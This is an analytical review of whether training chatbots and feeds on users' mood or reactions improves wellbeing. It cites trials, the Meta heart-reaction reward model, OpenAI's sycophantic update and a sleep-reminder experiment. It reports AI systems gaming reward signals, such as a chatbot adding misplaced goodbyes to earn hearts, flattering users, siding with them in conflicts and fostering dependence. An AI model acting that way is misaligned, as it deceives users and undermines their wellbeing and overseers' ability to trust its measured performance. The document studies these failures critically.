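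Goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Their share of all replies rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each attracted hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%. Most of the 28% increase therefore came from something else, probably the change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some of those users may have felt better, but hearts can't show whether they did. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals.

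The score still tracked hearts after training. The average heart score rose by 18% and 33% for the two retrained versions, which is consistent with the actual increases in hearts, given their margins of error. But the relationship between hearts and good replies broke down, and the correlation of 0.95 had not measured that relationship. A reward model can predict a signal almost perfectly while a chatbot learns to game that signal. Among the ten earlier versions, the ones that got more hearts may have been more pleasant to talk to in many ways, but training had not pushed any of them to find the easiest way to get a heart.

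Han and colleagues favour the lower weight and recommend using the score only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also suggest rewarding hearts only for replies that already have a high helpfulness score. That would probably eliminate most of the misplaced goodbyes, since a farewell is unlikely to score highly as a helpful answer to "hello". It would do less to prevent replies that are helpful enough but needlessly gushing.

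### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI had a related problem with users' approval rather than their emotions. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Because it made them all at once, it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed.

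The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

OpenAI said that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. A mood score might therefore have detected some of the harm that approval ratings missed, which is one reason to use inferred affect as a monitor. It would have been less useful when the chatbot praised a disastrous business plan, because the user might have been in an excellent mood.

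### Rewards from simulated users

Simulated users let researchers train a chatbot on emotional rewards without experimenting on people. Wang and colleagues used them to raise a small model's score for emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. The model's score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and its score for following instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6, while its coding score rose slightly. The researchers found no sign that it had earned the reward by writing longer replies. It offered more praise and empathy and rarely gave advice.

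Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user needs. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. Agreeing will presumably earn the chatbot a higher reward, even if a good friend would have said something else. In other scenarios, the user hopes for help reflecting on their own part in events. So training may teach the chatbot to work out which response the user wants, but it never rewards the chatbot for telling people something useful that they don't want to hear.

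The score also depends heavily on the simulated user's personality. When Wang and colleagues tested the best chatbot on simulated users who were more reserved and harder to please, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6, and real people vary far more than these two versions of one simulator. The chatbot scored 62.1 in everyday chat, as opposed to emotional support.

Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" in the sense that researchers can trace each change in the score to the simulator's stated reasoning. This doesn't show that a person would have felt the same. They do cite evidence that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships, but people can feel understood without being better off. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and the simulated user has no life after it, so the reward can't reflect whether someone later sleeps badly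 or stops confiding in their friends.

Even a simulation can include an independent check when the chatbot has a practical job to do. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the chatbot has to find places that meet the user's requirements and make bookings. The table compares different ways of rewarding a chatbot that already recognised emotions. Sentiment is the simulated user's average emotion, from −1 to 1. Errors are facts that the chatbot left out or made up.

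| Reward | Tasks completed | Sentiment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Sentiment only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

When only sentiment counted, simulated users became happier while the chatbot completed fewer of their tasks. The paper's explanation is that simulated users may respond well to replies with false or incomplete information. A real customer might be equally pleased with such a reply until she arrived at the hotel and found she had no room.

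Rewarding task success as well solved this problem, but sentiment then rose by only 0.010, compared with 0.062 when sentiment alone was rewarded. Some of the original gain may have come from pleasing users at the expense of the task, though adding a second reward would also have weakened the pressure to raise sentiment. In a repeat of the experiment with a different base model, rewarding sentiment alone increased completed tasks from 47.5% to 49.8%, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, although errors rose there too.

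### Text sentiment and reported mood in the same people

None of these chatbot experiments compared the emotional signal with users' own reports of their mood. *GenAI-DBT* did, but it only measured the emotion in people's messages and did not train the chatbot to raise it. The study randomly assigned 45 students to practise mindfulness for 30 days with a specialised chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot or a set of web pages. The specialised chatbot used exercises based on each student's situation to teach skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who find it hard to manage their emotions. Forty-two students finished.

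A classifier scored each student's first and last messages in a session from 0 to 10. The students also tapped an emoji before and after practising, and the researchers converted these emoji to the same scale.

| Average change within a session | Specialised chatbot (14 students) | General chatbot (13) | Web pages (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of messages | +4.28 | +1.59 | n/a |
| Reported mood | +0.61 | +0.14 | +0.31 |

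The difference in text sentiment between the two chatbots was large and statistically significant (0.99 standard deviations, p = 0.02), but the difference in reported mood was not significant (0.49 standard deviations, p = 0.23).

The specialised chatbot may still have affected mood. With groups of 13 and 14, a study would detect a true difference of 0.49 standard deviations only about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.3, so the effect on mood could have been zero or as large as the effect on text. The emoji scale had only five steps, which may also have hidden small improvements.

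With the specialised chatbot, text sentiment rose about seven times as much as reported mood, although the two scales may not be equivalent. Classifier error probably doesn't explain the difference, because students did write more positively by the end. Two people rated a sample of the messages without knowing which chatbot they came from. They mostly agreed with the classifier and saw a change in the same direction in 82% of sessions.

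The structure of the sessions may account for much of this. A student who describes a problem in her first message and reports on an exercise in her last will probably seem to have cheered up, whatever her mood. The specialised chatbot asked students for details of their situation before leading them through a skill. They typically sent it seven messages per session, compared with three for the general chatbot, so they had more opportunity to move from complaint to thanks. Questionnaires before and after the 30 days showed no significant differences between the groups in mindfulness or in difficulty managing emotions. That difficulty decreased across the whole sample, which included the students who had only web pages.

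A company choosing between these two chatbots by text sentiment would have picked the specialised one with some confidence, but it would have needed a larger study to choose by the students' own reports of their mood.

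## Whether raising mood improved people's lives in controlled trials

Even if a social network asked users how they felt instead of inferring it from their posts, its engineers would still have to show that making users feel better today leaves them better off next month. A trial can test this by raising the mood of randomly chosen people and comparing their wellbeing with a control group's weeks later. Few researchers have both raised people's mood and measured the same people's wellbeing later. More often, they change a chatbot or a feed and look for an effect on wellbeing without first checking whether the change made anyone feel better.

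### A better mood after each chat

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a direct test. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone talked to the same language model, but the researchers varied how much it acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They did this by training a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding it produced a warm chatbot that joked, described feelings of its own and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it produced a cold, formal one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths of the vector, and to discuss either their own life or UK policy.

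The table compares the two warm strengths with the two cold ones. The first five rows are in points on a scale of 100, and the last two are in standard deviations. The researchers recorded mood just before and after each chat, but only for people discussing their own lives.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of mood after a chat | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
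| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.04 | n/a (p < 0.001) |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month | 0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Warmth made people feel slightly better after a chat, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Both were measured by combining questionnaires, which mainly covered depression, anxiety and general wellbeing for emotional health, and loneliness and social connection for social health.

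The lift in mood also shrank over time. Mood after a chat fell by 0.12 points per session with the warm versions and by 0.04 points with the cold ones, though the decline for the cold versions was too small to distinguish from zero. At those rates, a difference that averaged 2.5 points would have started at about 3.3 and ended at about 1.8. The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank faster, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as ratings of the warm versions fell and those of the cold ones rose. A company that compared the versions after a single chat would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm ones a month later.

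Even if better moments do add up to better lives, this trial could hardly have shown it. Suppose each chat lifted mood by 2.5 points for an hour, and people were awake for 112 hours a week. Five chats a week would then raise their average mood for the week by about 0.11 points. If people's average moods had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented but reasonable figure), that would be less than 0.01 SD, and the trial's margin of error was 0.05 SD. For average mood to rise by 0.05 SD, each lift would have had to last more than six hours. The result is therefore consistent with the hedonist view that every pleasant minute counts.

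The trial is evidence against the idea that a pleasant chat leads to wider benefits, such as better sleep or the confidence to ring a friend. These benefits could have built up over four weeks, but the researchers found no sign of them. However, everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the result shows only that warm versions did no more for emotional health than cold ones. Both could have helped or harmed people compared with no chatbot.

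The topic of conversation had a small effect. At the end of the month, people who discussed their own lives had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed policy. To check whether the personal chats did harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one chat. After a month, the policy group had better emotional health than the people who had chatted once, while the personal group had about the same. This suggests that the personal chats did no harm but lacked the benefit of the policy chats. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

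### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the motivation to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can enjoy something less and less while wanting it as much as ever. The same can happen in a milder way when someone keeps opening an app that bores them. A score based on mood could at best measure liking.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This "separation distress" was 6.04 points higher with warm versions of the chatbot. It rose over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to it. Over the same month, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. In human friendships, excitement also fades, but understanding tends to deepen.

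Being sorry that something has ended is weak evidence of craving, because people also feel sorry when a holiday ends. The higher intention to seek AI companionship in future is closer to "wanting". In a behavioural test at the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. But on average people were no more likely to do so with warm versions than with cold ones, so the test only partly supports the questionnaires.

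In the trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency formation. They drew one trend line through each person's liking and another through their wanting, then counted everyone whose wanting sloped up and liking sloped down, however slightly. The 23% includes people who talked to cold versions of the chatbot. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two had been unrelated, about 28% would have shown the combination by chance. The actual figure was lower, which means liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do.

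The randomized comparison is better evidence that warmth can separate them. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the dependency pattern. When people who discussed their own lives with a warm version were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, there was one more for every 11. The effect is small for one person, but a popular product would affect many people. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the median model released in 2025 was closer to that level of warmth than to the extremes.

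*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes another trial, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for dependence. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to receive personal topics, practical topics or none. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but socialized less with other people. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether it caused either change.

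People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This part of the study was not randomized, so loneliness may just as easily have led to heavy use. For a given amount of use, people with either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than people who typed. That comparison may make the engaging voice look better than it is, because it leaves out any harm the voice does by making people talk for longer. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the largest group had the engaging voice and no set topic.

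Phang and colleagues also ran 25 classifiers over the conversations to detect signs of emotional involvement, such as affection towards the chatbot or requests for support, and compared the results with what people said about themselves. In a separate survey of about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, those who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start and people who used ChatGPT most also set them off more often. Some of the link with heavy use could be an artefact, because the researchers counted a conversation if any message in it set off a classifier, which is more likely in a long conversation.

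A company that took affectionate messages as a sign of happiness would therefore count some of its loneliest and most dependent users as happy. The messages might be useful as a warning, but the company would still need to know why they had become more common. Outside the trial, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as typed ones. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to speak or type, the chatbot produced more emotional cues of its own in typed conversations than with either voice. Much of the difference outside the trial probably comes from who chooses to speak to a chatbot and what they want to talk about.

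### Advice and flattery

A chatbot could also improve people's lives by giving them good advice, and then it would hardly matter how pleasant the conversation was. People seem willing to act on chatbots' advice, which Lennart Luettgau and colleagues studied in 2025. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that after 20-minute conversations, participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. According to Anderson and colleagues, the participants' wellbeing did not improve.

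The advice may have been too obvious to help, or people may have overstated how closely they followed it. One conversation is also very little, and good career advice can take years to pay off. People are at least somewhat critical of the advice they get. *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment in which they adopted moral advice less often when an AI justified it badly. Still, a company can't assume that people who act on a chatbot's advice benefit from it.

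*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how people responded to advice about a conflict from a flattering model and a non-flattering one. People who got the flattering model became less willing to try to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because it was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

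Approval and likely benefit therefore moved in opposite directions in the same experiment. The researchers measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, so the relationships may have turned out much the same. Some people who are told they were in the right also really were. But if Maria has quarrelled with her sister, tuning a chatbot to how Maria feels at the end of the chat would reward it for taking her side and ignore her sister's mood.

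Warmth and flattery are also hard to separate. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model over a slightly wider range of warmth than they used in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. People may have enjoyed the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them.

### Changing the feed

The evidence on feeds is less direct. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement algorithm left readers both angrier and happier, but they did not follow those readers to see whether the feelings lasted.

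In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed people's feeds for much longer, about six months around the 2024 presidential election. The 9,386 US volunteers installed a browser extension that altered what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each person was randomly assigned to either the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of the two also moved down insults and outrage. The others added news from reliable outlets, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or political posts likely to appeal to both parties.

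Unlike in Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, people in this experiment gave consent and reported how they were. Averaged over the five alternatives, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 SD, and wellbeing changed by −0.003 SD (95% confidence interval roughly −0.04 to 0.03). People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. This last measure was based on whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something they considered bad for the world.

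The worse experiences came mainly from the feeds that added news and those that challenged stereotypes. Adding news also reduced hostility by 0.044 SD, more than the average for the five. A network that tuned its feed for the most pleasant experience might well have dropped the added news. The feed that promoted compassionate posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility by a similar amount, 0.042 SD, with no significant effect on experience, so a designer does not always have to choose between reducing hostility and keeping the experience pleasant.

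The extension also placed short questions in people's feeds, including whether reading the platform that day made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. Few people answered, and the standard error was nearly 18 times as large as the estimated effect, so it is unclear whether the new feeds failed to improve mood or improved it without improving wellbeing.

Participants also had little exposure to the intervention. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where they spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. About half said they spent more than an hour and a half a day on social media, and participants probably saw most of their content on their phones.

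Trials that pay people to leave a platform altogether give an idea of how large an effect to expect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid US Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations (SD) compared with people who stayed. In two larger trials before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues compared leaving a platform for six weeks with leaving for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users.

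If giving up Facebook for six weeks has an effect of 0.06 SD, rearranging a few minutes of it each day probably has a much smaller one. The trial by Stray and colleagues had a standard error of 0.019, so it was unlikely to detect an effect below about 0.04 SD. Its null result rules out a large benefit or harm from these feeds, but few people had reason to expect either. The result is little evidence on whether a better feed on everyone's phone would help.

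### A reminder to go to sleep

Feeds pose another problem for anyone who wants to improve wellbeing, because the ranking algorithm keeps learning during the trial. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record friendly videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For a random tenth of its users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

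The reminders kept people up. During the campaign week, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the group with the boosted videos, and total use was 2.18% higher, although fewer than one in five people in that group had received a reminder. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the algorithm new data about users' tastes. It had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and because it rarely showed them any, it lacked the data to correct the estimate. When they watched the reminders, it updated its estimate and recommended more videos of related kinds. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of game videos in the recommendations was about 4% higher than in the comparison group, while the shares of book and car videos fell.

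This explanation fits with the effect outlasting the videos, but the researchers inferred it from patterns in what people saw and watched. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, which is surprisingly little if the algorithm had learned that users liked celebrities. People who stay up later may also simply watch more videos about games. Because the campaign was randomized, we can tell that it increased late-night use, whatever the mechanism, but the researchers didn't ask users how they slept or felt.

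Adding a wellbeing feature to a feed that ranks by engagement also gives the ranking algorithm new data about what holds people's attention. Suppose Maria's social network shows her a funny video whenever she reports a bad day, and she watches it to the end. The feature has worked as intended, but the algorithm may now show her twenty more and keep her up late. To find out how this affects her, the network would have to measure her sleep and mood as well as her response to the video, and follow her for weeks after removing the feature.

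### How long to wait and what to ask

Kirk and colleagues and Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a short World Health Organization questionnaire. It asks how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had days full of things that interested them. These questions largely measure mood. Neither trial's wellbeing results include life satisfaction, and only the question about interesting days comes close to measuring a sense of purpose. The trials can therefore show whether improving people's mood in the moment improves their mood over two weeks, but little about whether that makes their lives better overall.

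Some effects, good or bad, can also take longer to appear. A month is long enough for the novelty of a chatbot to wear off, as it did for the people who talked to warm versions, but a friendship that someone neglects in favour of a chatbot may take a year to fade. However, a measure taken after a year may miss a real benefit that people have adapted to. Ideally, researchers would measure people's wellbeing several times, including long after the trial ended.

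However, longer trials lose participants. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, but only 981 completed the 28 days. Stray and colleagues received 3,739 answers to their final survey, with no sign that people with altered feeds were more likely to drop out than others. If the people who leave are those who most dislike a product or have been hurt by it, the results from those who remain will make it look better than it is.

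An average near zero can also hide serious harm to a small share of people. Suppose a chatbot lowers the wellbeing of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by 0.02 SD, which is well within the margin of error in both of the large trials. If the chatbot had 100 million users, it would harm two million people. Researchers can look for such effects by following people who were lonely or depressed at the start, but they need to recruit enough of them, and a representative sample of the whole population will contain few.

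A company that wants to train on long-run outcomes also faces what Anderson and colleagues call a credit-assignment problem. If Maria's life satisfaction has risen by half a point after six months, it is very hard to tell which of a thousand replies caused the increase. Data on her mood after each reply is available at once and in huge quantities, so training tends to drift towards improving mood even when everyone involved agrees that the later outcome matters more.

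Given these limits, the trials also don't show that pleasant chatbots make people worse off on average, or that mood is irrelevant to wellbeing. But a company that proposes to tune its product to users' mood needs evidence that doing so will help them, and a result too imprecise to rule out a tiny benefit doesn't provide it.

### When mood and wellbeing rose together

Some trials have improved both how people felt and how they judged their lives. In Allcott and colleagues' 2018 trial, people who left Facebook for four weeks reported more happiness and life satisfaction at the end. During the trial, they also answered brief text messages about how they were doing, and those answers improved too, but not significantly. A company that had relied on those messages might have concluded that leaving Facebook had no effect.

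People who deactivated Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with family and friends and some watching television alone. Because they knew they had left, those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. The trial suggests that how people use their time affects both mood and life satisfaction. Since part of the benefit came from not having a feed, ranking cheerful posts higher could not produce the same benefit.

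Chatbots can also help when their designers aim at something other than a pleasant conversation. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained to deliver therapy, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, those who had used it had improved more than those on a waiting list, and they still showed greater improvement four weeks later. People on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, which tends to exaggerate the benefits of a treatment, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

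Therapy often makes people feel worse before they feel better, for instance when somebody who fears crowds practises going to the supermarket. A chatbot that scored each session by the patient's mood at the end would learn to postpone this kind of practice.

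## Which wellbeing measures could guide a system that shapes media

Most of the ways Maria's network could tune her feed without inferring her mood involve asking her questions. They differ mainly in what she has to judge (a moment, a video, an evening or her life) and in how long the network must wait for a useful answer.

### Six candidates

| Measure | What it captures | How soon and strongly one system can move it | How it can rise without any benefit | Whom it leaves out |
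|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred affect | Mostly expressed valence | Within seconds, strongly | Very easily, for example through ready-made cheerful replies | People who post little or hide their feelings |
| Self-reported momentary affect | Felt affect at one moment | Within minutes, moderately | Fairly easily, by asking at a good moment | People too busy or upset to answer |
| "Was this worth your time?" | A judgement of one item | Within minutes, strongly | Fairly easily, through content that flatters the viewer | People who skip surveys |
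| Delayed regret or endorsement | A judgement of an evening, a decision or a conversation | After days or months, moderately | Less easily, through pleasant endings or lowered standards | People who have left or forgotten |
| Life satisfaction | A judgement of life as a whole | After months, very weakly | With difficulty, through comparisons with people who are worse off | People who have left or ignore surveys |
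| Multi-part index | Affect, purpose, relationships and so on | After months, weakly | With difficulty, though its designers can pick convenient weights | People who won't finish a long questionnaire |

Asking Maria how she feels avoids the mistakes software makes when it infers emotion from sarcastic posts or condolences. But her answer covers only that moment, and the network chooses when to ask. If it asked just after showing her a friend's baby photos, her average rating would rise without the rest of her day changing. Asking at random times would prevent this.

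If Maria is asked whether an item was worth her time, she can say yes even if it made her feel worse. She might value a report that her employer plans layoffs, for example, while a mood score would count that report against the network. However, her answers about single items don't show whether she thinks the whole evening was well spent. She may find each of 40 three-minute videos worth watching and still think they weren't worth two hours of her evening.

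Delayed questions can reveal regret that immediate ones would not. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, but after weeks of it the user may wish the chatbot had been franker.

Later answers are also biased. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, and that they persist with things they have already invested in. Someone who has used an app for a hundred evenings may therefore be inclined to think the time was well spent. Asking can also affect the answer, because people partly work out what they want when asked. Since people remember how an experience ended better than how long it lasted, a feed could reduce reported regret by ending each session with a heart-warming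 video.

Life satisfaction and multi-part indices come closest to measuring wellbeing. An index can include purpose and relationships, which a company might otherwise sacrifice for mood, but somebody has to decide how much weight each part gets. If a new feed raises mood by 0.10 SD and worsens relationships by 0.04 SD, an index that weights the two equally rises by 0.03, while one that gives relationships 80% of the weight falls by about 0.01. It is safer to report each part separately and reject any change that clearly worsens one.

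Some indices also include measures that a feed can hardly affect. Stray lists the indicators in the OECD's Better Life Index, which include rooms per person, air pollution and life expectancy. Such measures are useful for comparing countries but would only add noise to a comparison of two feeds.

All six measures usually leave out people who don't use the product. If a chatbot takes Maria's side in a quarrel with her sister, some of the harm falls on her sister, but the company surveys only Maria.

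### How many people a life-satisfaction trial needs

Suppose the network wants to know whether a new feed improves life satisfaction by 0.03 SD. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points on the scale from 0 to 10, that is 0.06 points, equivalent to six in every hundred people moving up one point. An improvement of 0.03 SD is also half the effect that leaving Facebook for six weeks had on the index of happiness, depression and anxiety in the 2020 trial.

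The network randomly assigns people to the old or the new feed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where d is in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. For d = 0.03, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or roughly 17,500 people in each group. Because d is squared, an effect a third as large needs nine times as many people, about 157,000 per group.

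The required sample size counts only people who answer at the end. If only 39% complete the study, as in the month-long ChatGPT trial, the network has to recruit about 45,000 people per group. Asking everyone at the start as well would roughly halve the number needed, if people's first and last answers correlate at 0.7 and the analysis adjusts for the first answer.

A large platform could manage this for one important decision, but not easily for the 1,000 smaller design changes that its engineers might test in a year. Those tests would require 35 million answers, and each result would take months. Even then, with 17,500 people per group, each result would have a standard error of about 0.011 SD. If the true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01 SD, slightly more than half the variance in the results would be noise. The ten changes with the best results would then deliver,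 on average, less than half their measured improvement.

Ranking individual posts this way is impossible. Suppose a better feed raises Maria's life satisfaction by 0.03 SD over six months by choosing 10,000 posts slightly better. If each post contributes equally, one post adds 0.000003 SD, and detecting that would take about 1.7 trillion people per group.

### Why behaviour misleads even a well-meaning company

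A company that can't wait for life-satisfaction surveys will be tempted to go back to measuring behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why this can fail even if the company cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping somebody would take them away.

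In their model, impulse sometimes carries a user on to the next item. When it doesn't, a more thoughtful part of the user decides whether to stay. Let v be the value to Maria of a post she still wants to see, and W the value of whatever else she could do with that time. After each post, she still wants more with probability q, and impulse carries her on regardless with probability p. If she opens the app at all, she sees on average 1/(1 − q) posts that she wants and then p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. Her net benefit is

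(v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Length of session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.90, p = 0.50) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile (q = 0.944, p = 0.50) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| More compulsive (q = 0.90, p = 0.90) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More compulsive still (q = 0.90, p = 0.917) | 10 | 11 | 21 | −1 |

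The more worthwhile feed and the more compulsive one both lengthen her session from 11 posts to 19, so the network can't distinguish them by session length. Yet the worthwhile feed nearly doubles her benefit, while the compulsive one removes almost all of it. With the last feed, she would be better off never opening the app, and she will quit if she realizes this. Engagement can therefore rise steadily until just before users leave.

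Inferred affect has the same problem, because a "haha" reaction can be as impulsive as watching the next video. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that companies should ignore behaviour, since a platform can safely offer more of the content that people don't choose on impulse. They suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a platform distinguish this content from what people do choose on impulse. Survey answers are an obvious source of such data.

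### Training on predicted answers

Large platforms already combine surveys and behaviour in this way. In early 2018, Facebook told its product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, citing research that contact with friends is good for wellbeing. According to Stray's reconstruction from public statements, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, trained a model to predict which posts would lead to meaningful interactions, and ranked those posts higher. A related change to video recommendations reduced time spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, so the company was willing to give up some engagement.

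Facebook didn't publish an evaluation of how the change affected people's wellbeing. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook staff warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage, since angry posts attract many comments. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* cites the history of Facebook's metrics as an example of how little control engineers have over the outcome. A person may well call a conversation with a friend meaningful, but a ranking system can increase comments without producing such conversations.

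YouTube began surveying viewers about their satisfaction in about 2015 and later used predicted satisfaction in its recommendations. An earlier decision shows why it matters when a measurement is taken. YouTube stopped recommending lurid, tabloid-style videos, and after three weeks viewing time had fallen by half a percent. After three months it had recovered and even risen, apparently because people had found videos they liked better. If YouTube had judged the change only by viewing time after three weeks, it would have brought the lurid videos back.

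Predicted survey answers are better than inferred cheerfulness because the model learns from the user's own judgement rather than a stranger's reading of her words, and because the company can check its predictions against new answers. But a predicted answer is still an inferred proxy. When Maria hasn't answered, the network estimates her answer from her behaviour and from people who seem similar to her, and ranking by that estimate favours posts whose value the network overestimates. Training on a signal can also produce unwanted behaviour even when a model predicts that signal well, as when a Meta chatbot trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye at odd moments.

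The measures closest to wellbeing change too slowly and too little to train a system on. Predicting them provides enough training data, but it brings back the inference that surveys were supposed to replace. Collecting new survey answers while the system runs, including answers about randomly chosen posts, makes the predictions more reliable, but it can't make them reliable for long-term outcomes that nobody has yet observed.

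### Proposals for better targets

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends that platforms serve what users want on reflection and leaves the method to each company. It treats explicit settings as the most reliable evidence, so if Maria asks for more local news and nothing about dieting, the network should follow those settings. Few people use them, so for everyone else the institute suggests looking at the accounts they follow and at surveys, with predictions as a reasonable alternative where there are no direct answers. It also recommends outside surveys of whether people regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it. These are the most useful part of the proposal for Maria, because a network that chose its own survey questions could pick ones that make it look good.

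Settings can't solve every problem. Stray points out that most people won't change them, so the defaults have to be good, and that choices that suit each person can still be bad for a community. Stray proposes that companies identify the community a system affects, involve it in choosing an established wellbeing metric, and use that metric to judge the team, tune the algorithm or both. The companies would then evaluate the results and change the metric when it stops working. Involving people can be practical. In one project, researchers helped donors, drivers and charities model how they would trade off driving distance against neighbourhood poverty when sharing out donated food, and an algorithm then combined their rankings by vote.

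Nobody knows how to do this with a billion users, but it is worth attempting because choosing a metric is partly a political decision. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* warns that numbers can create an illusion of objectivity and so remove such decisions from democratic control. A community metric can also mislead. Stray notes that measured polarization might fall because a minority has been driven into silence. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* goes further than Stray and proposes recommenders that maximize a long-term metric of collective wellbeing. Such a metric would cover more of what matters than engagement does, but maximizing it would magnify the effects of its errors.

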